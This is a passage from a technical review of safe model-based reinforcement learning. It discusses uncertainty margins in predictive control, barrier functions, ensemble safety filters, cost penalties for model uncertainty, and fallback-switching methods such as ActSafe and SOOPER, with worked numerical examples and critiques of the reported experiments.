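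| Plans ready within 20 ms | 76.3% | 99.8% |

The car was almost 7% faster on average and drove more safely. However, the controller used before learning had no margin for uncertainty, and the car had several small collisions with the edge of the track. The car reached higher top speeds with this controller than with the later one, but often had trouble braking for slow corners. The experiment therefore compares a poor model without a margin to a good model with one. It shows that a better model makes a car faster and safer, but measuring the gain from shrinking a margin would have required a third controller with a wide, fixed margin.

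The margin was also thin, covering one standard deviation and only the first 20 of the 30 steps in each plan. In two dimensions, a region of that size contains only about 39% of a normal distribution. The chance of staying on the track was higher than that, since errors away from the edge do no harm, but the margin still falls far short of the near-certainty that a safety proof requires.

*Cautious NMPC with Gaussian Process Dynamics for Autonomous Miniature Race Cars* (Hewing, Liniger and Zeilinger, 2017) reports similar gains in lap time and constraint satisfaction from an earlier simulation. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (Gould, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) returns to strict error regions, which contain every state the car could reach under the paper's assumptions. Its planner cut safety violations by more than 99% in a racing simulation and drove a model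 car without a crash.

### Requiring five networks to agree

A planner can also get its error regions from an ensemble of neural networks. In *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024) train five networks that each predict a sequence of error regions. When a reinforcement learning agent proposes an action, a safety filter looks for the most similar action that begins a safe plan. The plan must keep all five sequences within the limits and bring them back to a set of safe states. When the networks make similar predictions, the sequences overlap and need little more room than one, but as the predictions diverge, the sequences spread out and the most pessimistic one limits which actions the agent can take.

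Plans must return to a set of states that grows during training. This set includes every state from which the filter has found a safe plan, and all the unchecked states between them. Gronauer and colleagues use an estimate of this set from several rounds earlier, so that the agent can't immediately exploit a new mistake in the model.

The method needs only 8,000 initial measurements from a cautious controller, which take less than three minutes to collect at 50 measurements per second. In simulations of a pendulum, a cart with a pole, a two-jointed arm and a drone, it violated the constraints much less than the alternatives, except that one of them did about as well on the drone. Its final reward was slightly below that of the best-performing alternative. When the networks only had to correct a physical model whose parameters were off by 20%, violations fell by roughly another factor of ten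 with no loss of reward.

Sometimes no plan satisfied all five networks. This happened in at most 2% of steps on most tasks, but in up to 39% on the arm. The filter then reused its previous plan, and after enough consecutive failures it allowed plans to violate the hard limits with a penalty. The safety argument also requires the real path to stay within or between the regions the networks predict, and that can fail if all five share the same error.

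### Barrier functions

A *control barrier function* limits how fast an agent may approach the edge of the safe set, so the agent doesn't need to plan a whole route. The function, b(x), is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. In a common version for systems that move in steps, every action must satisfy

b(next state) ≥ α b(x),

where α is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Suppose a slow robot can stop within one step, b is its distance from a wall, and α is 0.8. The robot may use up at most a fifth of the remaining distance in a step: 2 metres when it is 10 metres away, but only 20 centimetres when it is 1 metre away.

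If the model is uncertain, the worst possible next state must satisfy the condition:

b(μ(x, u)) − L_b βσ(x, u) ≥ α b(x),

where L_b limits how fast b changes between states. With an error bound βσ of 50 centimetres, the robot has to stop advancing 2.5 metres from the wall, because a fifth of any shorter distance would be less than the possible error. Once data have cut the bound to 5 centimetres, it can advance to within 25 centimetres.

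A fast car's barrier function has to account for speed as well as distance, because the car could be a metre from the wall and unable to stop. The function could be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. At 10 metres per second and 20 metres from the wall, b would be 3.0 if friction might be as low as 0.3, and 10.7 if it were known to be at least 0.55. Here, learning about the road enlarges the safe set as well as reducing the error in each step.

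*Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) describes the usual way to apply a barrier function. A controller that may be unsafe outputs an action, and the computer finds the closest action that meets the barrier function's condition by solving a quadratic programme, a relatively easy kind of optimisation problem.

*Neural Barriers* (2026) tests how a learned error bound changes such a filter. A filter with a fixed worst-case bound stayed safe but was cautious. Another, which updated its estimate of the model's error at every control step, violated the safety limit. The new method trains a neural network alongside the controller. It stayed safe in all the experiments shown and became less cautious as data arrived, though it adapted more slowly at first than the filter that updated at every step, because the network needed time to learn. Its margin also depends on how sharply the model's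 error can change from one state to the next. A high value for this makes the filter too cautious, much as an overestimated Lipschitz constant stopped safe equilibrium exploration.

All this assumes a valid barrier function, which is often difficult to find. The algorithm in *Learning Barrier Certificates* learns one as a neural network, together with the dynamics model and the policy. During training, it searches the current safe set for states whose worst predicted next state is outside the set, and adjusts the barrier function to exclude them. As the model improves, it predicts fewer possible next states, so the algorithm can certify more of the state space.

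The researchers tested the algorithm on four simulated tasks, three of which put the highest rewards close to the safety limit. In one, the agent had to hold a pole at the steepest tilt at which the motor could still balance it. The agent had no safety violations on any task. The four rival methods had many, including at least 80 unsafe runs on the simplest pendulum task. A barrier function that the researchers wrote by hand also had many violations, and it earned low rewards.

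The result has no strict guarantee, because the algorithm uses the average predictions of its ensemble to approximate the set of possible next states, and its search may miss the worst one. The tasks also had only two to four state variables. *CAPSULE* (2026) criticizes earlier work combining barrier functions with reinforcement learning more broadly, for either using simple test settings or assuming known dynamics. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts a learned barrier function inside a predictive controller and derives how the barrier condition for the real system depends on the learned ensemble's error.

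### Safe and near-optimal control

Most of these methods learn from whatever data the agent happens to collect, so a car that drives cautiously may never collect the data showing that a fast corner is safe. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, September 2025) presents an agent, SageDynX, that decides when collecting such data is worth a detour. SageDynX learns during a single continuous run, whereas ActSafe restarts the system for each episode, which is often impossible outside a simulator.

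SageDynX keeps a set of all the dynamics that fit within its error bounds. Each new measurement can only remove candidates from the set. The agent makes two kinds of plan:

- The *optimistic* plan earns the highest reward possible under any candidate. The agent may pick whichever candidate is most favourable, so no policy the method aims to match can earn more.
- The *pessimistic* plan has to satisfy the constraints and end in a known safe set under every candidate. The agent scores it by the reward under the average prediction minus a penalty for uncertainty along the route. The real reward should be at least this high.

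The agent stops exploring when the pessimistic score is within a chosen tolerance of the optimistic one. With a tolerance of 5, it would continue if the scores were 70 and 95 but stop if they were 86 and 90. In the second case, much of the dynamics may still be unknown, such as how a racing car handles in reverse, but learning more could gain the agent at most 4 points.

If the gap is larger, the agent looks for a third plan. This plan must be safe under every candidate and, under at least one of them, pass through a state where the model is still very uncertain. The agent follows the plan until it has collected a useful measurement, then updates the model and plans again from its current state. It always keeps a safe route back to the safe set but rarely has to take it.

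The agent can't be sure of reaching the uncertain state, because it doesn't know the dynamics. Suppose it aims for a corner with unknown grip. If it gets there, it measures the grip. If it ends up far from its predicted path, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere on the way, and the measurements from there are informative instead. Prajapat and colleagues prove that every such plan yields at least one useful measurement.

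They also prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never violates a constraint, stops exploring after a finite number of updates, and ends with a policy close to the best available. The available policies don't include those that come too near a constraint or those the agent could discover only through unsafe ones, as with the cells beyond the gap in the corridor. The reward guarantee also covers only a fixed number of steps ahead.

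The proof assumes a known maximum for the noise, a known complexity bound B, and a safe starting set where the agent already knows the dynamics accurately. Noise also limits how close to optimal the agent can get, because small deviations compound over the steps of a plan. With the most common kernel, the number of measurements any method needs for such a guarantee grows at least as fast as the inverse square of the tolerance, so halving the tolerance requires at least about four times as many measurements.

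The researchers tested SageDynX ten times each on a simulated drone that had to trace a heart shape in wind and a simulated car that had to follow an oval track. They measured the total distance between the agent and an ideal agent that knew the dynamics from the start. One comparison method planned with its initial data and never updated its model. Another only explored for the first 500 steps with the drone, or 1,000 with the car. SageDynX's total distance was about a tenth of either method's, and the researchers observed no constraint violations on either task.

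The comparison with the agent that never learned is closer to the one missing from the miniature racing experiment, because both agents allowed for uncertainty from the start. In a third test, with a pendulum, the agent that never learned avoided high speeds to stay safe and strayed far from the ideal path. But the average prediction improves along with the error bounds, so even this test doesn't separate the benefit of a smaller margin from that of a more accurate prediction. The advantage over the other rival partly reflects how long the researchers made it explore.

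The guarantee doesn't cover these experiments. A computer can't check infinitely many candidates, so SageDynX checked 15 samples for the drone and the car and 50 for the pendulum. The proof requires an extra margin to cover the candidates between the samples. Prajapat and colleagues left out this margin and instead adjusted the number of samples until the constraints held in practice.

### Computing cost

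A predictive controller has to finish computing each plan before the next action is due. The computation time depends on the length of the plan, the number of models the plan has to satisfy and the amount of data each model uses.

| Method | Main work at each step | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | Find one action that meets the condition | No time given for the methods above |
| Hewing and colleagues | Plan 30 steps with one Gaussian process | 17.2 ms on average |
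| Prajapat and colleagues, car | Plan 31 steps that are safe for 15 sampled models | 32.0 ms on average |
| Gronauer and colleagues | Find a plan that is safe for five networks | No time given, but the search was the bottleneck in training |

The two times come from different computers and tasks, so the comparison is only rough. Both were short enough, since the miniature car needed a plan every 20 milliseconds and the simulated car every 60. A barrier function usually requires the least computation at each step, but somebody has to find the function first, and learning one can take a lot.

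Hewing and colleagues met their deadline by simplifying the Gaussian process. Computing its uncertainty takes work that grows with the square of the number of data points, so they replaced the 325 measurements with 10 representative points, which made that computation about a thousand times smaller. They placed the points along the previous plan, because the next plan is usually close to it. The approximation is poor elsewhere, but the car is unlikely to go there in the next half-second. The learned model also saved time, because the car strayed from its plans less often and the controller rarely had to make a large correction.

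None of these planners needs a grid of states, which limited the previous section's methods to small systems. Gould and colleagues also avoid the computationally demanding preparation that an earlier planner required, and can handle systems too large for existing methods. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) computes error regions for neural networks about 100 times faster than one earlier tool and produces regions of similar size. These regions contain every state that the learned model could predict, but they cover the real system only if engineers add a calibrated bound on the model's error.

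## Adding model uncertainty to the predicted cost

In the previous section, safety margins were mostly distances: the car stayed so many centimetres further from the wall than a perfect model would require. A cost budget has no wall, so a margin for uncertainty has to be an amount of cost as well. The usual method keeps the budget d fixed and charges every imagined step its predicted cost plus a penalty for the model's uncertainty:

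E[ Σ γᵗ (c(sₜ, aₜ) + λσ(sₜ, aₜ)) ] ≤ d.

The average is over runs the agent simulates in its learned model, σ is the epistemic uncertainty, and λ is a weight that converts uncertainty into cost.

Suppose d is 25 and, ignoring the discount γ, a plan of 100 steps has a predicted cost of 15. With λ = 1 and σ = 0.2 at every step, the penalty adds 20, and the agent must reject the plan because the total is 35. If more data reduces σ to 0.05, the penalty falls to 5 and the total to 20, so the agent may use the same plan. The constraint therefore loosens on familiar routes without any change to d or λ.

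The penalty also gives different costs to the two warehouse aisles that a plain cost threshold did not distinguish. The familiar aisle's cost might stay at about 2, while the cost of the aisle the robot has never entered might rise to 12.

Because the budget covers the whole run, the agent can offset a short unfamiliar stretch with a low-cost route elsewhere. If 80 of the 100 steps have σ = 0.05 and the other 20 have σ = 0.2, the penalty is 4 + 4 = 8 and the total is 23, which is within the budget. This lets the agent collect data in unfamiliar areas. But if those areas include a staircase where a fall would cost 100, a penalty of 4 is far too small, so the method's safety depends on the choice of λ.

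Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) used an early version of the penalty to control a robot's speed in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*. They trained networks to output a score, which a logistic function converts into a probability of collision, and added λ standard deviations to the score before converting it. For example, a score of −4 means a 2% chance of collision. With λ = 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 raises that to 3%, and a standard deviation of 3 raises it to 27%. Adding the uncertainty after the conversion would have had little effect, because probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly vary even when the scores vary a lot.

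The cost of a collision in the method grows with the square of the speed, so the robot moves slowly where its predictions are uncertain and speeds up where they are more certain. In training, a quadrotor and a radio-controlled car had far fewer dangerous collisions with this method than with methods that ignored uncertainty. However, the method sets no limit on the collision cost. It trades the risk of a collision against progress on the task, so a large enough reward can outweigh the risk.

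### Conservative and Adaptive Penalty

In *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021) put the penalty inside a constraint and proved that it can keep the true cost within the budget. They start with a single step at which the model predicts a slightly wrong next state. The resulting error in the predicted cost is the difference in expected later cost between that state and the true one. Adding up these differences over all the steps of the imagined run, with the discount, gives the whole gap between the true cost and the predicted cost.

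Each difference has a limit. If the rest of a run always costs between 0 and 50, and the model assigns 2% of the probability to the wrong next states, one step can hide at most 1 unit of cost. In general the limit is a constant, which depends on how much future cost can vary, times the distance between the predicted and true probabilities. If the penalty is at least that large for every state and action, then

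true cost ≤ predicted cost + penalties.

The agent can compute the right-hand side without interacting with the real environment, because the sum is over the states it visits in the model. Any policy that meets the budget with the penalties included must therefore also meet it in the real environment.

The remaining problem is to find a penalty that is large enough without knowing the true probabilities. When there are finitely many states and actions, Ma and colleagues use

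u(s, a) = √( |S| / (8n) · ln(4K|S||A| / δ) ),

where n is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and K is the number of policies the agent will use during training. With probability at least 1 − δ, all K policies are safe. Four times as many tries halve the penalty.

The formula needs a great deal of data to give a useful bound. One of Ma and colleagues' experiments used grids of 64 squares with four actions, 30 rounds of training and 500 observations per round. Spread evenly, those observations amount to about 59 tries of each action in each square by the end. With δ = 0.1, u is then about 1.3, but the error it is supposed to bound, the share of probability the model puts in the wrong place, can never exceed 1. Even after all the training, the theoretical penalty would be at least as large as it would be for a completely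 wrong model. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this penalty can be so conservative that no policy satisfies the constraint.

In practice they replace it with λ/√n and adjust λ after every episode:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J − d)),

where J is the cost the agent really incurred and α sets the speed of adjustment. With d = 25 and α = 0.1, an episode that costs 30 raises λ by 0.5, and one that costs 20 lowers it by 0.5.

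Ma and colleagues tested this on 100 random grids, where the agent slipped in a random direction 20% of the time. Without a penalty, an average of 10.2 of the 30 policies exceeded the cost limit. Fixed weights reduced that average to between 6.0 and 0.7, with fewer violations at larger weights, but all of them earned less reward. The adaptive weight had no violations and earned 99% as much reward as the agent without a penalty. Ma and colleagues also suggest that the first policy may break the constraint, to explain why its reward was higher than the best safe policy's. That is hard to reconcile with a count of zero violations, unless the count leaves out the first policy.

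The adaptive rule's results are weaker on two harder tasks. In the first, a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah has to keep its average speed below 152. It is also rewarded for speed, so the best safe policy runs just under the limit. In the second, a car has to race on random tracks without ever skidding, using only images. Each cell gives reward, cost at the end of training, and the number of episodes that violated the limit.

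| Weight | HalfCheetah, 100 episodes (limit 152) | Car racing, 200 episodes (limit 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,588 / 198.1 / 80.0 | 26.9 / 9.3 / 184.0 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 / 179.9 / 70.0 | 35.4 / 2.3 / 149.0 |
| 1 | 1,093 / 111.5 / 0 | 6.2 / 0.4 / 30.3 |
| 10 | −37 / 5.4 / 0 | 1.0 / 0.4 / 52.0 |
| Adaptive | 1,456 / 144.3 / 1.7 | 21.7 / 0.4 / 93.3 |

Ma and colleagues reasonably conclude that the adaptive weight balances reward and safety better than any fixed weight. It earned more reward than a fixed weight of 1, but it had more violations on both tasks. On the race track, it skidded in nearly half of its training episodes. It compares more favourably with model-free methods. On HalfCheetah, PPO-Lagrangian needed ten times as many steps to reach a similar reward and cost, and it violated the limit in 108 episodes in the process.

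The adaptive rule raises λ only after an episode goes over budget, so it cannot prevent the first violations. Like the thresholds that moved with the agent's record, it also loosens the constraint in unfamiliar places after success in familiar ones. After a month of faultless driving on dry roads, λ might fall from 2 to 1. On a dry road with σ = 0.05, that lowers the penalty per step from 0.1 to 0.05. On ice, where σ might be 1, the penalty falls from 2 to 1, so the largest reduction comes in the conditions the agent knows least.

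### Taking the worst of several models

An agent doesn't need a λ if it keeps several models that all fit the data and judges each policy by the highest cost that any of them predicts. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach with an agent named LAMBDA. The agent draws five world models from an approximate probability distribution over models, simulates the policy in each, and keeps the highest cost estimate. If the five estimates are 12, 15, 18, 21 and 27, the policy fails a budget of 25 even though the average is 18.6. As the models come to agree, the highest estimate moves towards the average and the constraint loosens.

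LAMBDA also takes the highest estimate of reward, so in unfamiliar places it is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about safety. An agent that was pessimistic about both would have little reason to explore.

As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six tasks from Safety Gym, the predecessor of the Safety Gymnasium tasks described above. The robot's only input was a camera image. LAMBDA was the only agent to meet the cost budget on all six tasks by the end of training. It needed one or two million steps, whereas the model-free agents had trained for ten million, or a hundred million for the four-legged robot. LAMBDA failed to learn the task of pushing a box to a goal, and As and colleagues attribute this to how little of the scene the robot could see. A version that averaged over the five models found policies that were less safe and earned less reward.

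LAMBDA was safe only at the end of training, and As and colleagues left safety during training as an open problem. Part of the problem was how its optimiser searched for a policy. It puts a penalty weight on cost and raises that weight when the estimated cost is over budget, so it can pass through many unsafe policies before it settles on a safe one.

As, Krause and Sukhija (2024), in *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, changed the optimiser. Their agent, CERL, also judges each policy by the worst forecast in an ensemble, but it maximises

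reward + η log(d − worst-case cost),

where η is a small positive number. The logarithm falls without limit as the cost approaches the budget. With d = 25, it is 2.3 at a cost of 15, 0 at 24, and −4.6 at 24.99. An optimiser that starts from a safe policy and takes small enough steps therefore never crosses the budget.

On three Safety Gym tasks with extra obstacles, CERL stayed within the cost budget of 25 throughout training, while LAMBDA and constrained policy optimisation each took about 1.5 million steps to come within it. CERL's final reward was slightly lower than LAMBDA's on one task and about the same on the other two. As and colleagues point out that the optimiser's formal guarantee depends on conditions they could not verify. They also point out that CERL bounds only the average cost, whereas many real applications need safety in every state.

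### ActSafe: exploring to enlarge the set of safe policies

Neither LAMBDA nor CERL deliberately gathers the data that would loosen its constraint. Suppose the best policy is safe, but the models' predictions of its cost still differ, so its worst-case cost is 40, which is above the limit. If the policies that currently look most rewarding never visit the states where the predictions differ, the uncertainty remains and the agent never uses the better policy. SafeOpt solved this problem for single decisions by trying some only to expand the safe set. ActSafe, by As and colleagues, does the same for whole policies.

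In its theoretical form, ActSafe keeps every dynamics model that lies within the error bounds of all episodes so far. The worst-case cost of a policy π is its highest expected cost under any of these models, written P(π). The agent begins with at least one policy that it knows to be safe. It may add a new policy π′ when some policy π already in the set satisfies

P(π) + D(π, π′) ≤ d,

where D is an upper bound on how much the true costs of the two policies can differ. It depends on how different their actions are and how sharply the cost and the dynamics can change.

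If d = 25 and P(π) = 18, for example, the agent may add any policy with a D of at most 7. If more data about π lower its worst-case cost P(π) to 14, this limit rises to 11, even though the true cost of π may have been 12 throughout.

Safety follows if the true dynamics are among the plausible models. In that case, the true cost of π is at most P(π), so the true cost of π′ is at most P(π) + D(π, π′), which is within the budget. The same reasoning applies to each later policy in turn, starting from the original safe set.

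ActSafe first explores for a fixed number of episodes, ignoring its task. In each episode, it picks the safe policy with the highest total σ along its path, under whichever plausible model makes that total largest. Uncertainty therefore counts as a reward in this phase, but it also raises the worst-case cost, which must stay within d. ActSafe then switches to the task and looks for the policy with the highest reward among those it can now certify as safe.

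As and colleagues prove that the expected cost stays at or below d in every episode, and that after n* episodes of exploration the agent can find a policy within ε of the best in a certain reachable set. Both results hold with probability at least 1 − δ. The reachable set contains the policies the agent could add in H rounds of expansion if it knew the cost of every policy already in the set to within ε.

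The proof makes the usual assumptions of Lipschitz continuity and a known complexity bound B, and it also assumes that the noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step. A safe starting policy is crucial, according to As and colleagues, because nobody can expect an agent with no prior knowledge to be safe. They suggest that this policy could come from a simulator or from recorded demonstrations.

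The numbers in the theorem are far from practical. The bound on n* grows with the sixth power of the episode length T, so doubling the length makes the requirement at least 64 times as strict, and for an episode of 1,000 steps T⁶ is 10¹⁸. The distance D contains a term that grows with T². With 1,000 steps and a maximum cost of 1 per step, an allowance of 7 would admit only policies whose effects on the next state differ by less than about 7 millionths of the noise level. These are worst-case bounds, and real systems may need much less, but nobody could run the algorithm with these numbers. As and colleagues say the algorithm is hard to implement for continuous states and actions, and they use the theory as a guide to a simpler version, which drops D and accepts any policy whose own worst-case cost is within the budget.

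### What happened in the ActSafe experiments

The experiments closest to the theory used Gaussian processes. A pendulum had to avoid spinning faster than 6 radians per second, with a cost budget of zero. A cart with a pole incurred a cost whenever it moved more than half a unit from the centre, with a budget of 0.75. The agent explored for ten episodes and then used its model to plan how to swing the pole upright. It estimated the worst-case cost by simulating each plan many times with different draws from the model and taking the highest total cost.

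ActSafe incurred no cost on either task while it learned. A version of ActSafe that planned with the average prediction did incur cost, as did OPAX, which explores uncertain states without any constraint. The first comparison is more informative because that version differs from ActSafe only in leaving out the allowance for uncertainty. Both alternatives reached a higher reward than ActSafe, so safety somewhat reduced performance here.

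For the image-based tasks, As and colleagues used an ensemble of neural world models and the log-barrier optimiser from CERL, and replaced the search for the worst model with the penalty c + λσ. They also gave every agent a warm-up of 200,000 steps, 4% of the total, to gather data without having to be safe. They describe this as a stand-in for practice under supervision, and say that a network with random initial weights cannot be safe without some prior knowledge. At 1,000 steps per episode, this is 200 episodes, which a team with a real robot would need somewhere to run.

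After the warm-up, ActSafe exceeded the cost budget of 25 much less than LAMBDA, constrained policy optimisation or a version of SafeDreamer did, but earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. The optimiser mattered as well as the penalty. When As and colleagues replaced ActSafe's optimiser with LAMBDA's, the agent exceeded the budget during training, even with the same warm-up data.

Exploration clearly helped when rewards were rare. On three tasks where the robot received little or no reward until it was close to success, ActSafe did far better than an agent that pursued only the reward, and it exceeded the budget just once. In another test, a cart had to swing up a pole and received a reward only when the pole was upright and the cart was near the centre. OPAX needed 1.25 million steps of free exploration to learn enough about the dynamics, while a million were enough for ActSafe. The constraint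 kept ActSafe's cart near the centre, where the reward was, so it had a smaller area to explore. A safety constraint can therefore speed up learning, at least when it rules out places that are useless for the task.

In the image-based experiments, σ may be unreliable over long imagined runs, because Berger and colleagues found this problem with disagreement between networks in the same type of world model. If ActSafe has the same problem, the penalty will be too small in unfamiliar situations. The low number of violations suggests that this was not a serious problem on these tasks, but the experiments did not measure it directly.

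### Choosing the weight

The proofs do supply a value for λ. Wendl and colleagues, who use the same penalty in SOOPER to decide when a fallback policy should take over, derive

λ = C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √m) · β/τ.

Here C is usually the highest possible cost of one step, m is the number of state variables, β is the multiplier that turns σ into an error bound, and τ is the standard deviation of the environment's noise. The factor γ/(1 − γ) appears because one wrong prediction can affect every later cost. Dividing by τ makes the penalty smaller when the environment is noisier, because the predicted and true outcomes then overlap more and a small error in the average makes little difference to what may happen next.

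For a cart with a pole, which has four state variables, λ is 5,940 when C = 1, γ = 0.99, β = 2 and τ = 0.1. The plan at the start of this section had 10 units of its budget left to cover uncertainty over 100 steps, so its average σ would have to fall below 0.000017. With measurement noise of 0.1, a Gaussian process would need about 35 million measurements at a single point to reach that σ there.

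So researchers choose a smaller λ by trial. As and colleagues cite a proof that a suitable λ makes the penalised cost an upper bound, but then tune λ. Thomas and colleagues similarly proved safety for an agent that assumes the worst outcome its model allows, but trained theirs on the average over the ensemble because the worst case was probably too conservative and hindered exploration. They also found that raising the penalty for entering an unsafe state reduced violations but slowed progress.

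Tuning λ weakens the proof's guarantee, because the bound holds only if the penalty covers the effect of the model's error in every state the policy visits. Staying under budget in a set of trials shows only that λ was large enough for the states the agent visited in those trials, and constraints are loosened to let it visit others. The right λ also depends on the scale of σ. Where σ is far too small, as in the ensemble Singh examined, a tuned λ would have to compensate, and the people tuning it might not notice.

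The penalty's effect also depends on what σ measures. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that researchers have interpreted such penalties as measuring randomness, lack of data or both. For HalfCheetah, Ma and colleagues used the largest noise level that any of their networks predicted, with no term for disagreement between the networks. A penalty of that kind can stay high on loose gravel however often the robot crosses it, because the robot's motion there is partly random. The predicted cost already includes the effect of this randomness, so the penalty counts it a second time, and more data does not loosen that part of the constraint.

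The difficulty is greatest when the agent cannot gather real data before it has to be safe. *SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) trains a robot entirely in simulators with different physical settings, such as friction, and then deploys it. The paper proves that the real cost stays within the budget if the penalty added to the predicted cost covers the worst gap between the simulators and reality. Computing that gap would require data from the real robot, so *SPiDR* instead sets the penalty to λ times the variance between the simulators' predictions. Robots on two real platforms met their constraints without further training, and did at least as well on their tasks as robots trained with the same variety of simulators but no penalty.

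This substitute works best when the real world is close to the simulated ones, because simulators, like the networks in an ensemble, can all share the same error. As and colleagues also note that any penalty shrinks the set of policies the agent may use, and can keep it away from rewarding places that are safe. In SPiDR the penalty cannot shrink after deployment, because the robot has stopped learning.

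ActSafe can start in a simulator and continue to learn outside it. In one test, the agent trained for 300,000 steps, then moved to a second simulation with different motors and floor damping. Versions without the penalty or without the log-barrier optimiser did not always stay within the budget after the move. The full version always did, although the penalty sometimes reduced its reward. As and colleagues describe a trade-off between the simulator's accuracy and how much pessimism the agent needs, so a team with a poor simulator will probably need a larger λ and wait longer for the constraint to loosen.

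## Switching between the learning policy and a safe fallback

A cautious policy trained in a simulator can be a useful fallback for a learning policy that nobody has proved safe, even if it is slow at its task. Before taking an action the learning policy proposes, the agent checks whether the fallback could still keep it within the safety limit afterwards. If not, the fallback acts instead.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) requires the combination of learned policy and fallback to be safe on every run. It also aims to let the learned policy act as often as possible, but this is not a firm requirement. The learned policy can be any neural network, because the safety argument depends only on the fallback. In *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019), the fallback consists of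 a recovery policy that steers the system to a resting point and a simple controller that keeps it there. The agent is safe as long as it stays within the states from which this fallback works. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review of such methods, calls these states the recoverable set.

Suppose the car from the braking example makes this check every half-second, and its fallback is to brake as hard as it can. At 20 metres per second it travels 10 metres between checks, so the learning policy may act only if the car will still have room to stop after another 10 metres. Before testing its brakes, the car has to allow 100 metres to stop, so the fallback must take control 110 metres from an obstacle. After the tests it has to allow only 31 metres, so the fallback can take control at 41 metres instead. The learning policy keeps control for another 69 metres, with the same safety limit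 and fallback.

### SOOPER: keeping enough budget for the fallback

SOOPER, which Wendl and colleagues published in January 2026, applies this check to a cost budget. The learning policy may take action aₜ in state sₜ if

cost spent so far + γᵗ Q(sₜ, aₜ) < d.

Q is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the fallback for the rest of the episode. It is the predicted cost plus the penalty for model uncertainty described in the previous section. If the test fails, the fallback takes over until the episode ends.

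For example, let d be 25 and ignore the discount γ. The agent has accumulated a cost of 12, the model predicts that the action and the fallback will add 8, and the uncertainty penalty is 6. The total is 26, which exceeds d, so the fallback takes over. If more data reduce the penalty to 2, the total falls to 22 and the learning policy may act in the same situation.

The test depends only on the future cost of the fallback, which stays the same policy throughout training, so it does not require predicting what the learning policy will do later. The learning policy can therefore enter places that the fallback would avoid, as long as enough budget remains for the fallback to get out again.

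Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

C(π̄ₙ) ≤ d for every episode n,

where π̄ₙ is the learning policy combined with the switch. At the start of an episode, the fallback's worst-case cost is within the budget by assumption. Each time the test passes, the budget covers the next action and the fallback's worst-case cost after it. If the next test fails, the agent can hand over, because the previous test already allowed for that. If no test ever fails, the cost spent never reaches d.

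The proof makes the same assumptions about the model, the noise and the dynamics as ActSafe's proof. The fallback must meet the budget under every dynamics model that the agent initially considers possible. It must also incur no more cost from any state than the best safe policy would, which is a demanding requirement for a policy trained elsewhere. The guarantee covers only expected cost, and Wendl and colleagues leave constraints on particular states to future work.

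### Training in a world that ends early

The agent improves its learning policy inside its model. An imagined run ends as soon as the fallback would take over, and the agent receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback would earn from there. Suppose the fallback would earn another 30 from the entrance to a corner. If the agent can earn 50 by taking the corner a little more slowly, without triggering the switch, it learns to slow down.

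Some earlier methods also ended runs early, but their designers had to choose the final reward by hand. In SOOPER, the final reward matches what the agent can expect after switching to the fallback. The training problem has no constraint, so standard reinforcement learning algorithms can solve it.

When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings in tests on a cart with a pole and a simulated race car, costs stayed high because the learning policy received no signal that it was triggering the fallback. In the full version, the fallback took over less and less often during training.

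SOOPER also rewards the agent for visiting states where its model is uncertain. Unlike ActSafe, it has no separate exploration phase. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which builds on this work, replaces the bonus for uncertainty with a requirement that each run collect enough information. The agent then follows the most rewarding plan unless that plan would collect too little information.

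Because SOOPER pursues its task from the first episode, Wendl and colleagues can limit the total reward it loses while learning, called its *regret*:

Σₙ [R(π\*) − R(π̄ₙ)] ≤ constant × Γ^(7/2) × √N.

The sum runs over N episodes, π\* is the best policy that meets the budget, and Γ measures how much the agent could learn about the dynamics in that time. If Γ were constant, four times as many episodes would double the bound on the total loss and halve the bound on the average loss per episode. But Γ grows with N, so the bound guarantees a falling average only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N. Γ eventually grows that slowly for very smooth dynamics, but may not for rougher ones.

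The proof splits the loss into two parts. One comes from the learning policy not yet being the best one, and the other from the fallback sometimes taking over unnecessarily. The second part is at most proportional to the model's uncertainty. Since the best policy is safe, the agent has less reason to interrupt that policy as the uncertainty shrinks.

### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

On five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the fallback under altered physics, such as a pole of a different length, and then let the agent learn under the true physics. SOOPER stayed within the cost budget throughout training on all five, though each reported cost is an average over 128 runs, so some individual runs may have exceeded the budget. Where a rival method also met the budget, SOOPER earned at least about as much reward. The rivals all started from the same policy and included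 SAILR, an earlier method that also switches to a fallback.

In another test, on the cart-pole task, a larger uncertainty penalty made the agent meet the constraint more reliably but reduced its reward. Wendl and colleagues describe the loss as modest.

The most demanding experiment used a real remote-controlled race car that took 60 actions a second. It had to reach a goal behind three tyres, despite delays in its controls and in the cameras that tracked it. Hitting a tyre incurred a cost that rose with the car's speed, and leaving the arena also incurred a cost. The fallback came from a physics simulator. Across five random seeds, the car ended training with about twice the reward of its starting policy and met the cost constraint throughout.

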